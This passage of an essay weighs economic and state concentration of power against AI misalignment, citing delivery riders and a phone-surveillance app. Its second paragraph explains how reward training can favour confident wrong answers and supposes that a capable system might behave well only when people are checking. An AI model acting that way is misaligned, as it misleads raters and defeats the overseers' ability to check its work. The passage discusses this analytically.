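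Much of this is persuasive. Software already manages delivery riders by rules they can't see, and it didn't have to be superintelligent to do so. A company that warns of catastrophe may also hope for rules that only large companies can afford to follow, but its warning can still be correct. To show that economic power is the *only* serious danger, one would have to show that AI systems will reliably do what their owners want, and the way developers train them gives reason to doubt that.

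The reward model shows one way a system could become misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Raters can reward only what they notice. If a confident wrong answer looks better to a tired rater than a hesitant correct one, the scores will favour confidence, and training will push the chatbot towards it. The problem could be more serious with a more capable system, which might learn to behave well only when people are checking. Better pay and more time for raters would help with the first problem but less with the second, because even an expert with plenty of time might not see what was wrong.

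The companies hold most of the evidence about how they trained and tested their systems, so outsiders worried about corporate power and those worried about misalignment share an interest in getting access to it.

Very capable AI could also concentrate economic power more than ever before. The Indian riders had some influence on 31 December because the companies needed them to deliver orders. A firm whose machines could do the deliveries, dispatching and accounts would lose nothing in such a strike. Governments similarly need soldiers who obey, clerks who process orders and citizens whose work they can tax. A ruler who could replace most of them with AI would have less reason to listen to any of them.

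In that case the system could be perfectly aligned with its owner, and its obedience would be the problem. Public ownership might prevent a private monopoly, but it would give the same systems to the state that tried to install Sanchar Saathi on every phone. It also would not make a misaligned system safe, because a ministry would find it just as hard as a company to work out what the system was doing.

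The weight each danger deserves depends largely on how capable AI becomes. If progress stopped now, wages, surveillance and ownership would matter far more than loss of control, and O'Sullivan would be mostly right in practice. If systems come to outperform people at nearly everything, workers will lose their bargaining power at about the same time as developers lose the ability to check the systems' work.
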